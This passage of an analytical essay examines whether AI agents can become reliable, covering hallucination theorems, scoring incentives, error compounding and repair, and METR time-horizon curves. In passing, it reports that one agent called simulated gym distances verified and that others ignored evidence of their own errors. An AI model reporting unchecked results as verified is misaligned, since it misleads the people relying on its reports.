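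Other theorists have studied what a model gives up by avoiding errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, describes the result of *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) as a trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data either produces some invalid output or fails to produce the full range of valid output. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that hallucinations exist from the claim about their rate, and derives new lower bounds on the rate. It also points out that, without a further assumption, one form of Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it.

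The birthday theorem matters less for agents than it may seem to. The details of Mei Davis's order are one-off facts that no model can learn in training, but an agent can look them up in the shop's database. The theorem also does not cover an agent that finds the right order and then misreads the shop's rules.

### Declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion, which many readers drew from their work, that hallucinations are inevitable. One of their headings reads "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", and they prove this with a trivial counterexample. A program with a fixed database of questions and a calculator never hallucinates if it answers what it can and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because its output doesn't match the distribution of human text, but it doesn't need to. OpenAI's *Why language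 models hallucinate* states that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are still avoidable, because a model can abstain.

Xu and colleagues also accept that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering. If it answers some questions outside its training data, it will hallucinate in some possible world. But a model that answers only when it has good grounds could still avoid many hallucinations.

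Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing because developers reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. The later version of their study, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), proposes telling the model how the test penalizes errors. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

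Kalai and colleagues tried this on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about the headline score would have left it out. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty tested. Without it, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was three or nine points. They would have scored higher by never answering, even though the instructions stated the penalty. The results therefore show that the theorem's limit can be avoided, but that good models at the end of 2025 did a poor job of avoiding it.

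An agent that abstains also leaves its task undone. If it can't tell which of two changes saves Mei Davis more money, it can pass her to a member of staff, which is much better than filing the wrong one. Her employer can then see a failure that would otherwise have been hidden, but still has to pay someone to finish the job. Abstaining may not be an option at all for work that no one can safely stop halfway. It can make an agent's failures predictable and less harmful, which are both part of reliability, but it does not make the agent succeed more often.

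### Tasks that take too much computation

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that some tasks require more computation than a language model performs. They estimate that a model performs roughly N² · d operations on an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, whatever the tokens mean. On their machine, a small Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an equation. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that some tasks need more steps than a given limit allows. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model must hallucinate when its prompt contains a task of size n (with n smaller than N) that takes on the order of n³ steps or more, and that agents can't reliably check one another's answers to such tasks.

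Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, has drawn a broader conclusion about agents: "There is no way they can be reliable." Landymore quotes him in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* and notes that the paper he co-wrote had not been peer-reviewed.

The proof does not support so broad a conclusion. N² · d is the number of operations in a single pass through the model, but a model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and an agent may write many thousands. The 1965 theorem applies to the total time spent on a task, which includes every pass. Sikka and Sikka reply that "intuitively" they don't believe the extra tokens of reasoning models help, because each step is still limited and the token budget is too small. But an ordinary computer solves hard problems by taking many steps, each far simpler than a language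 model's. They are right that the token budget is too small, but it can be raised by spending more money.

The theorem also applies only to large tasks. Since n is smaller than N, n³ can exceed N² · d only when n is larger than d, and d is typically in the thousands. For n = 17, n³ is only 4,913, while the Llama model performed 109 billion operations. Sikka and Sikka also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without doing the full computation, so their theorem does not establish that the answers will be wrong.

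An agent can also use tools. If it has to multiply two large matrices, it can write a few lines of code and run them, and the multiplication then takes as long as it would for anyone with the same computer. Some tasks are too large for that computer, but this limit applies equally to a human expert. As Kalai and colleagues note, even an AI with superhuman capabilities can't break the laws of computational complexity.

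The argument need not apply to outside checkers, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, Xu and colleagues expect models to hallucinate when asked to find numbers in a set that add up to a given total. Finding them can take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed answer by adding the numbers. Sikka and Sikka choose a harder case, confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest of about 10^17, and they rule out the shortcuts that real planners use. But a delivery company can use a good route without proof that it is the shortest.

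A related argument holds that no program can detect all hallucinations, because the problem is at least as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which Turing proved impossible in general. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which offers its own impossibility theorem, interprets this to mean that checking every fact in real time is impractical. A shop needs to check much less, and can confirm that a refund went to the right card with a single database lookup.

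Xu and colleagues say that their theorem about all computable models is "inapplicable" to models with access to external knowledge, though they leave open how well such access works at scale. The kind of tool matters. A calculator gives the same results in every possible world, so a diagonal proof could treat the model and its calculator as a single program and contradict its output. This would not work for a database that records the truth, because its contents change when the truth does. The system can still fail if the database is wrong or the agent misreads it.

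These theorems generally apply to people too. If a computer could in principle imitate a person's brain, one can construct an answer key that contradicts that person's answers. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from their name, though people usually know that they don't know it. The theorems therefore can't explain why an agent would be less dependable than a competent employee, and they don't rule out an agent that is much more dependable.

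### Expecting unreliability to last in practice

Arachne Mag made this case in mid-2026 using measurements. It cited a test of tax work on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded in about 78% of attempts but solved only about 29% of tasks in all five runs. The second figure is almost exactly 0.78⁵, the score expected of an agent that is equally likely to fail at any task. The magazine also estimated that the effective computing power behind AI had grown about 10,000-fold since 2022, and questioned whether another increase would fix the unreliability that remained.

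That question counts against the engineering view only if the failures have stayed the same. People write new tests largely because models have mastered the old ones, so the best models can look equally unreliable every year while failing less at any fixed set of tasks. Arachne Mag finds that scores on two tests of realistic work improved more slowly than a broad index of capability. But it compares average success rates, which it has already argued are a poor measure of reliability, and one of the two tests is part of the index.

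Several of its other reasons concern the pace of progress. Computing power may become harder to finance, electricity may run short, and governments may restrict powerful models, as the Trump administration did when it suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Any of these could delay reliable agents by years, but none sets a minimum error rate. Marcus's forecast also covered only the year in which he wrote, when he expected nothing beyond demonstrations of agents. Companies have since put agents to work, but Pan and colleagues (2026), whom Arachne Mag cites, found that 68% of those in real use took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

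Arachne Mag's best argument for a lasting limit is that the work keeps changing. Firms alter their products and rules, customers disagree about what a good result looks like, and training a model on a new task may take months and millions of dollars. The failure rate can therefore stop falling even though every failure is fixable. If developers remove half of an agent's existing failures each year while changes in the work add new failures on 2% of tasks, the failure rate just after each year's changes settles at 4%. If developers remove 90% instead, it still settles at about 2.2%. To get much lower, an agent would have to cope with changes as they happen, for instance by reading the new rules and asking about anything unclear.

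## Whether mistakes accumulate or get corrected over a long task

LeCun bases his claim that autoregressive models are doomed on a short calculation, which appears in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), his slides for a lecture at Harvard. Suppose every token a model produces has a chance e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The first token is right with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)², and an answer of n tokens with probability

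P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

The calculation also applies to an agent if e is the chance of a mistake in one step, such as a tool call, and n is the number of steps. At e = 1%, the agent has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and about a one in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000. If e falls to 0.1%, it has about a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without a mistake. Reducing the error rate tenfold therefore allows about ten times as many steps, but at any fixed error rate a long enough task is almost certain to fail.

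### Three assumptions

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems meet its assumptions. The formula assumes that e is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that no error is repaired. PPC Land reports that LeCun explicitly mentions independence in his later slides.

A constant error rate is unlikely because some steps are much harder than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates a few key tokens, where the model makes a real choice, from the many that follow almost automatically. If a text of 1,000 tokens contains 20 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the rest have an error rate of 0.001%, the whole text is correct 81% of the time. With a uniform error rate of 1%, it would almost never be correct. But the chance of success can avoid exponential decline only if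 the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If a task twice as long requires twice as many real choices, the chance of success still declines exponentially, though more slowly than with a uniform 1% error rate.

Agents don't always do much worse on longer tasks. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score for completed subtasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Part of the difference may arise because human working time is only a rough guide to the number of steps an agent needs.

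The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. Khanal and colleagues argue that errors cluster because "a confused agent tends to stay confused", and they expect this to make results on long tasks more variable. But for a given average error rate, clustering also leaves more runs with no errors. Suppose an agent errs on 0.1% of steps in half of its runs and on 1.9% in the other half, perhaps because it sometimes misunderstands the request at the start. The average is still 1%. After 300 steps, 37% of its runs have no errors, compared with 5% if errors were independent.

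LeCun's argument depends most on the assumption that errors are never repaired. His slide shows the correct answers as part of a branching tree of all possible texts, and a text that leaves this part can't return, because the model doesn't delete tokens it has produced. But a model can write down a wrong number, notice it and correct it two lines later. *Beyond Exponential Decay* credits this objection to the writer Gwern, who argued in 2023 that such corrections are incompatible with an error that can only grow. If "correct" means that the final answer is right, a text with a corrected mistake never left the set of correct answers. LeCun could keep the formula by defining e as the chance of a mistake that is never repaired, but e would then no longer be the rate of visible mistakes and could be far smaller.

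A better argument for LeCun's conclusion is that a model gets little practice in recovering from mistakes if it only imitates published text, which seldom shows its writers' slips and corrections. After a mistake, such a model may continue as if it were correct, which takes it further from anything it saw in training. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) discusses this compounding under its usual name, exposure bias. Reinforcement learning weakens the argument because it can reward a model for recovering from its own mistakes.

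### What repair changes

The effect of repair is easiest to see in a model with two states. An agent is either on track or off track. While it is on track, each step has a chance e of taking it off, and while it is off track, each step has a chance r of bringing it back. If P_t is the chance that the agent is on track after t steps, then

P_(t+1) = (1 − e) · P_t + r · (1 − P_t).

This chance settles at the level where departures and returns balance, so that e · P = r · (1 − P). Solving for P gives the long-run share of time on track:

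P = r / (r + e).

If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step (e) and a 20% chance of repairing one (r), it is on track about 95% of the time. If it starts on track, its chance of being on track falls to within a tenth of a percentage point of that level in 20 steps and stays there, whether the task has 100 steps or a million. The share of time off track is roughly e/r when e is much smaller than r, so doubling the chance of repair helps about as much as halving the chance of a mistake. Repair helps much less when it is unlikely to succeed, and with r = 1% the agent is on track only half the time.

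*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same equation for a model that repeatedly reviews its answer to one question. Each review has some chance of fixing a wrong answer and some chance of spoiling a right one. Accuracy therefore approaches a ceiling, which is below 100% unless the model never spoils a right answer.

### Errors that nothing can repair

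The two-state model assumes that the agent can always get back on track. Suppose instead that each step also has a chance u of an irreversible error, whether or not the agent is on track at the time. The chance of being on track after n steps, once the early steps are past, is then

P = (1 − u)^n · r / (r + e).

This gives LeCun's exponential again, with u in place of e. The table uses e = 1%, r = 20% and u = 0.01%, so about one error in 100 is irreversible.

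| Steps | No repair | Every error repairable | Some errors irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% | 96% |
| 69 | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% | 86% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | 95% | 35% |

The dispute is therefore about how many errors are irreversible and how well agents notice the rest. LeCun is right that an agent with any constant rate of irreversible errors will fail if the task is long enough. But at an irreversible error rate of u = 0.01% per step, the chance of avoiding such an error stays above 50% for 6,931 steps, a hundred times as long as without repair.

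*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that irreversible errors are a greater danger for agents than for chatbots. A user who spots a chatbot's wrong answer can ignore it without further consequences, but an agent's wrong action can have effects that last beyond the conversation. An early wrong action can also limit which corrections are possible later, as when an agent files Mei Davis's exchange too soon.

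How often an agent's errors are irreversible depends partly on its tools. If a mail program moves deleted messages to a trash folder, a wrong deletion can be undone until someone empties the folder. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves matching copies of the agent's context and its working environment, so that the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with information from the failed attempt. This works only in an environment that the system controls, since restoring the agent's files does not reverse a payment or recall an email. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that restoring can also do harm, because the agent can repeat actions it had already completed, including payments.

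### Long tasks that need no planning

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use LeCun's formula to reach a much more hopeful conclusion. If each step succeeds with probability p and nothing gets repaired, the number of steps an agent can complete at a success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent with 99% accuracy per step can complete a 69-step task half the time. Raising that accuracy to 99.5% doubles the length to 138 steps, and raising it to 99.75% doubles it again to 277. Someone who looked only at single-step scores would think progress was slowing, even though task length kept doubling. LeCun considers longer tasks at a fixed error rate, while Sinha and colleagues examine what happens as the error rate falls.

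They also tested how well models carry out a long task when they are given the plan and all the necessary knowledge. The knowledge is a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. The plan is a list of these words. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

The researchers first gave open models one word per turn and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models lasted longer, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns. The models were almost perfect when they only looked up numbers or only added them,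 so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping track of the total.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers, varied how many of the replacements were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the whole history was correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, but smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, so the length of the text was part of the problem. The more errors the history contained, the more mistakes even the large models made. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. It probably happens because models are trained to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a record full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

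*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula for self-conditioning, in which the average error rate grows by a constant factor at each step. If the factor is 1.02, an error rate of 1% on the first step becomes 3.8% by step 69. That factor is only an illustration, because nobody fitted the formula to data. Self-conditioning makes further errors more likely after the first one, when the agent needs to recover. It doesn't make a flawless run less likely, because in such a run the agent has no earlier errors to imitate.

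Reasoning removed the effect. Qwen3 models that wrote out their thoughts before answering were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains models to succeed at the task rather than to produce a plausible continuation. Another possible explanation is that the models approached each turn afresh because they no longer saw their earlier reasoning. The test measured whether a model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Reasoning therefore kept one mistake from causing others, but the result doesn't show that the models corrected the first one.

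Telling models to check their work helped less. When told to recheck the previous total in every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context sooner. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Taking a majority vote among several answers at each turn also helped only slightly.

In the last test, models received all the words at once and could reason before answering. The table gives the longest list each model added correctly at least 80% of the time.

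| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If the formula holds, GPT-5's result corresponds to one unrepaired mistake in about 9,800 steps. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, managed at most six steps, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100. R1 also produces one token at a time, so this improvement did not require the redesign that LeCun considers necessary. The models are from 2025, and adding numbers is far simpler than most work people give to agents. Success on this test is necessary for long real tasks, as Sinha and colleagues say, but not sufficient.

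They looked for the same pattern in failed runs from more realistic tests, using existing descriptions of what had gone wrong. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of simulated household tasks. These figures are rough because it is often debatable which step in a run was wrong.

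### How often agents repair their mistakes

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured error correction in 1,259 runs of agents operating websites and desktop programs. Two language models identified errors in the records, and three researchers checked every one. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It identified the mistake on the next step and returned to the airline's page three steps after that.

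The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) without help. They repaired 55% of errors on tasks from OSWorld, the test of desktop work, and 33% on web tasks. The median repair took two steps on OSWorld and three on the web, but the slowest took 78.

These figures don't fit a single repair rate. A median of two steps implies that r is about 30%, and at that rate only about 3% of errors would last ten steps. Yet 45% of the errors on OSWorld were still there when the run ended. Some of them may have happened too late for the agent to repair, but agents seem to correct many errors either almost at once or never. An error that the agent never repairs harms the result as much as an irreversible one, even if the agent could have undone it.

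In the formula, u should therefore include every error that goes unrepaired, for whatever reason. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs 55% of its mistakes, u is 0.45%, and the even point moves from 69 steps to only 153. To reach 6,931 steps, the agent would have to repair 99% of its mistakes. This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because some unrepaired errors turn out not to matter. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 21% of the tasks on which they made errors and repaired none. They completed 60% when they repaired every error but just 18% when they repaired only some, since a few repairs are of little use if one serious error remains.

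Newer models are better at repair. On OSWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46% of its errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months later, repaired 66%. The difference was about the same on tasks where all three models tested on OSWorld made errors. At the same 1% error rate, this improvement would move the even point from 127 steps to 203. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76% of later errors of the same type but only 48% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues take this as a sign that agents learn from a repair during a task, although some types of error may just be easier to repair.

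Small models do much worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that an agent built on Qwen3-8B made errors in 79% of its runs on one test of tool use and 96% on another. It later repaired only 19% of the faulty steps and corrected every error in just 14% of the runs that contained any. A language model judged both the errors and the repairs.

Agents can also notice a problem and still fail to fix it. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29, and the agents responded in some way in 34. None of the responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the agent made a new plan but kept the false belief that caused the trouble, so it soon got stuck again in a slightly different way. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged evidence of its error but carried on unchanged. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some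 gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Wang and colleagues chose only failed runs, so their figures can't show how often repair works in general. They do show that long tasks can fail without any irreversible action. In 92 of the 95 runs, the agents changed nothing in any system they shared with others, so in principle they could have started again. The error typically appeared less than a fifth of the way through the run, which left plenty of time to correct it.

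Returning the agent to an earlier point would not have been enough in most of these runs. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and a restored agent would have repeated it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a method meant to prevent such repetition by undoing the agent's actions while keeping what it learned from the failed attempt. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points, which is useful but leaves most of the problem of noticing and correcting errors unsolved.

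## How far agents are from almost never failing

Only a few agents have step-by-step records that show when they go wrong and whether they recover. METR has far more data on finished tasks, which show how success falls as tasks get longer. Its headline figure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which an agent fails half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 it is about 12 hours. An employer who wants to leave an agent unattended would rather know its 99% horizon, the length at which it fails once in 100 attempts. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon for any model. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, three plausible curves for how success falls with task length give estimates from less than one minute to ten minutes.

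The 50% horizon doesn't measure how close an agent is to almost never failing, because agents with the same 50% horizon can fail at very different rates on shorter tasks. One agent might complete every task shorter than 11 hours and none longer than 13. Another might complete 60% of ten-minute tasks and 40% of tasks that take a month. Both could have a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but the first would have a 99% horizon of about 11 hours, while the second might not reach 99% on tasks of any length.

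### Three curves

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with how long patients live or machines last. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which for an agent is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possibility, a hazard rate that stays constant throughout the task. If t is the task's length in human working time and h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is then

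P = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is LeCun's formula for accumulating errors, with human working time in place of tokens. Ord found that the resulting curve, which has one adjustable number, fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

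In METR's data, people's success rates fell more slowly on longer tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. About half of human attempts succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, about 6% would have succeeded on 12-hour tasks, but more than 20% did.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change during a task. It can be written as

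P = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The shape parameter k (unrelated to the k in pass^k, which is the number of tries) determines how the hazard rate changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, at about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. He found no clear link between k and model size. Newer models had a lower hazard rate at every point in a task, but it fell at much the same pace as in older ones.

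In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his constant hazard rate was probably wrong. He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A low, human-like k would produce that pattern, yet the model's estimated k was like that of other agents. He suspects that the data for any individual model are too noisy.

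If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower k does better on tasks longer than the horizon and worse on shorter ones. People who hope that agents will develop a k as low as a human's want them to do better on long projects, but at an unchanged 50% horizon the agents would also fail more often on short tasks.

The third curve is METR's own, the log-logistic, in which P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). METR uses it to describe how success depends on a task's difficulty, with human working time as a proxy for difficulty. It does not describe when during a task an agent fails.

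### The 99% horizon of a 12-hour agent

The table compares the curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. All the figures are calculated rather than measured. The log-logistic column uses a β of 0.866, which means the odds of success fall by 45% each time task length doubles. The Weibull column uses a k of 0.6.

| | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3 h 52 min | 2 h 25 min | 1 h 49 min |
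| 99% horizon | 10 min | 3.6 min | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% horizon | 1 min | 15 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 23% | 20% |

The log-logistic and Weibull curves give nearly the same success rate on tasks four times as long as the horizon, and their 80% horizons are similar, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of six. Ord reports a larger gap, with the Weibull horizon a twentieth as long as the log-logistic one. The gap depends on k and β, so a Weibull curve with a k of 0.9 gives a 99% horizon of 6.5 minutes, which is longer than the log-logistic figure.

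METR's data can't show which of the two curves is right. Ord says the log-logistic fits slightly better, but he slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible on general grounds. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". On a 3.6-minute task, the log-logistic curve in the table predicts one failure in 100 attempts and the Weibull curve nearly three. Telling the curves apart would take several hundred separate tasks of about that length, but METR's whole collection has only 228 tasks of all lengths. Running the same few tasks hundreds of times wouldn't help much, since it would mostly show whether those tasks were easy.

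METR gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. The tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times. The results would also be more sensitive to broken tasks. If one task in 100 is impossible because of a design mistake, even a perfect agent scores 99%.

The 50% horizon is also uncertain. For Opus 4.6, it could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, so even if the log-logistic curve with this β were exactly right, the 99% horizon could be anywhere from a minute and a half to 20 minutes.

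None of these small numbers should be taken literally, as the human curve shows. A k of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half give people a 99% horizon of about six hundredths of a second. No task is that short, and a curve fitted to tasks of minutes and hours isn't good evidence that people fail at one in 100 of the simplest things they do. The 37 seconds in the table should be treated with the same caution. The data do support the weaker conclusion that an agent with a 12-hour horizon probably can't do even one-hour tasks with 99% reliability, since it would fail at least 5% of them under all three curves.

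### Whether a falling hazard rate shows recovery

Hamilton inferred the falling hazard rate, a k below 1, by comparing tasks of different lengths. METR's scores record only whether each run passed, not when an agent went wrong. A k below 1 could therefore mean that agents correct mistakes or learn what the job requires during a task, and people's lower k could mean that they do this better. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would give the same result without any recovery.

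Suppose an agent attempts 200 long tasks. It has a 1% chance of failing in each hour on 100 easy tasks and a 50% chance on 100 hard ones. These hazard rates stay constant, and the agent never recovers from mistakes. In the first hour it fails 51 of the 200 tasks, or about 26%. By the tenth hour almost all the hard tasks have failed, so nearly all those still running are easy, and the hourly failure rate is about 1%. The average hazard rate has fallen because the mix of surviving tasks has changed.

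Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original essay, and METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the mixture is real. On tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always solved a third and never solved another third. If those tasks had all been equally hard for it, with a 50% chance of success on each run, six runs would all have succeeded on only one task in 64 and all failed on another one in 64. Tasks that take people equally long can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

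The human figure has the same weakness. METR separates the results by model, but it pools the attempts of many people with different levels of skill. Even if each person had a constant hazard rate, the pooled rate would fall as tasks got longer, because successes on the longest tasks would come mostly from the most skilled people. This pooling may explain some of the gap between 0.37 and 0.6.

Length and difficulty are also hard to separate. A task may take a person all day because it needs one rare insight or because it consists of a thousand routine edits. METR tries to exclude the second kind. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. This makes the tasks more realistic, but it also means they are not the simple chains of equal parts that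 a constant hazard rate would most naturally describe.

Some failures may have little to do with task length. If an agent misreads 2% of requests however short they are, short tasks will fail more often than a constant hazard rate predicts, and the fitted k will drop below 1. Such an agent has no 99% horizon, because it fails at least one task in 50 at any length. To fix this, a developer would have to improve how the agent interprets requests, since better recovery from errors later in the task wouldn't correct the initial misreading.

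The step-by-step records of Duan and colleagues show that agents recover from some mistakes, but k doesn't measure how often. An employer who knew in advance which tasks in the mixture were easy for the agent could hand over only those, and might get 99% reliability on tasks much longer than the 99% horizon. But finding them takes more than a few trial runs, because an agent with an 89% success rate on a task has about an even chance of passing six times out of six.

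### How long another nine takes

With a constant hazard rate, each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the horizon by a factor of ten. At high success rates, the factor is about 14 for the log-logistic curve in the table and 46 for the Weibull. If horizons at every success rate double together as models improve, reaching the same horizon with one more nine takes three to six doublings, depending on the curve.

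| | Doublings per nine | At 196 days per doubling | At 89 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.3 | 1.8 years | 10 months |
| Log-logistic | 3.8 | 2.1 years | 11 months |
| Weibull | 5.5 | 3 years | 16 months |

METR measured the two doubling times, one over the period since 2019 and the other since 2024. Ord, assuming a constant hazard rate and a doubling time of seven months, calculated that agents can do tasks of any given length 99% of the time about four years after they can do them half the time, and 99.9% of the time about two years after that. On this reckoning, if an agent could do 12-hour tasks half the time in early 2026, its successors would do them 99% of the time by about 2030. With a doubling time of 89 days, they would reach 99% in 2027 under a constant hazard rate and in 2028 under the Weibull curve.

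These calculations favour the engineering view, because each additional nine of reliability arrives after a finite and roughly equal wait. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan likewise expect each nine to take about as much effort as the last. But if each doubling requires much more computing power than the one before, each nine can cost more than the last even if the wait stays the same.

The waiting times also depend on the assumption that all horizons grow together. The evidence for this is good at moderate success rates. In METR's first study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. METR expects the same of higher success rates, and Ord shows that this would require the hazard rate to fall by the same factor at every point in a task. Nobody has checked the assumption at 99%. An agent that misreads 2% of requests could double its 50% and 80% horizons for years without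 ever having a 99% horizon. The curve with a 99.5% ceiling, which METR's data don't rule out, has no 99.9% horizon however good the model becomes. The waiting times therefore can't be evidence against a permanent floor on the failure rate, because calculating them assumes there isn't one.

### The 80% horizon in tests and at work

The highest success rate for which METR reports a time horizon is 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, Naam gives three hours in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and four in his later essay. That is a 12- to 16-fold increase in little more than a year, although METR changed its collection of tasks in between. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, so its 80% horizon is at most about a quarter as long. A constant hazard rate would make it nearly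 a third as long, so the lower ratio is a little more evidence for Ord's revised view.

OpenAI's records of its own research work give a much lower figure. Naam's September essay, which draws on data from January to July 2026, reports that the company's agents succeeded without human help 86% of the time on tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. Naam put their 80% horizon at roughly 15 minutes and found July's results similar to the average for the whole period, which suggests that the horizon hardly moved in half a year. In November Naam updated the estimates to 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

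Naam compares these figures with the time horizons that benchmark scores predict for the newest models, and finds that they differ by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. The predictions come from a rule of thumb that converts an index of general capability into a time horizon, so both sides of the comparison are uncertain. Part of the gap may also come from different ways of estimating how long a task takes. METR times contractors who are new to the project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a METR horizon of three to four hours could correspond to as little as 18 to 24 minutes on OpenAI's scale, which is close to what Naam found.

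OpenAI's November figures show that success rates on tasks of two to eight hours at least doubled between March and October, but that can be true even if reliability has hardly improved. When METR's curve is fitted to those figures, the 50% horizon more than doubles, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 17. On this reading, OpenAI's agents got much better at hard tasks they used to fail and only slightly better at short tasks they mostly completed already.

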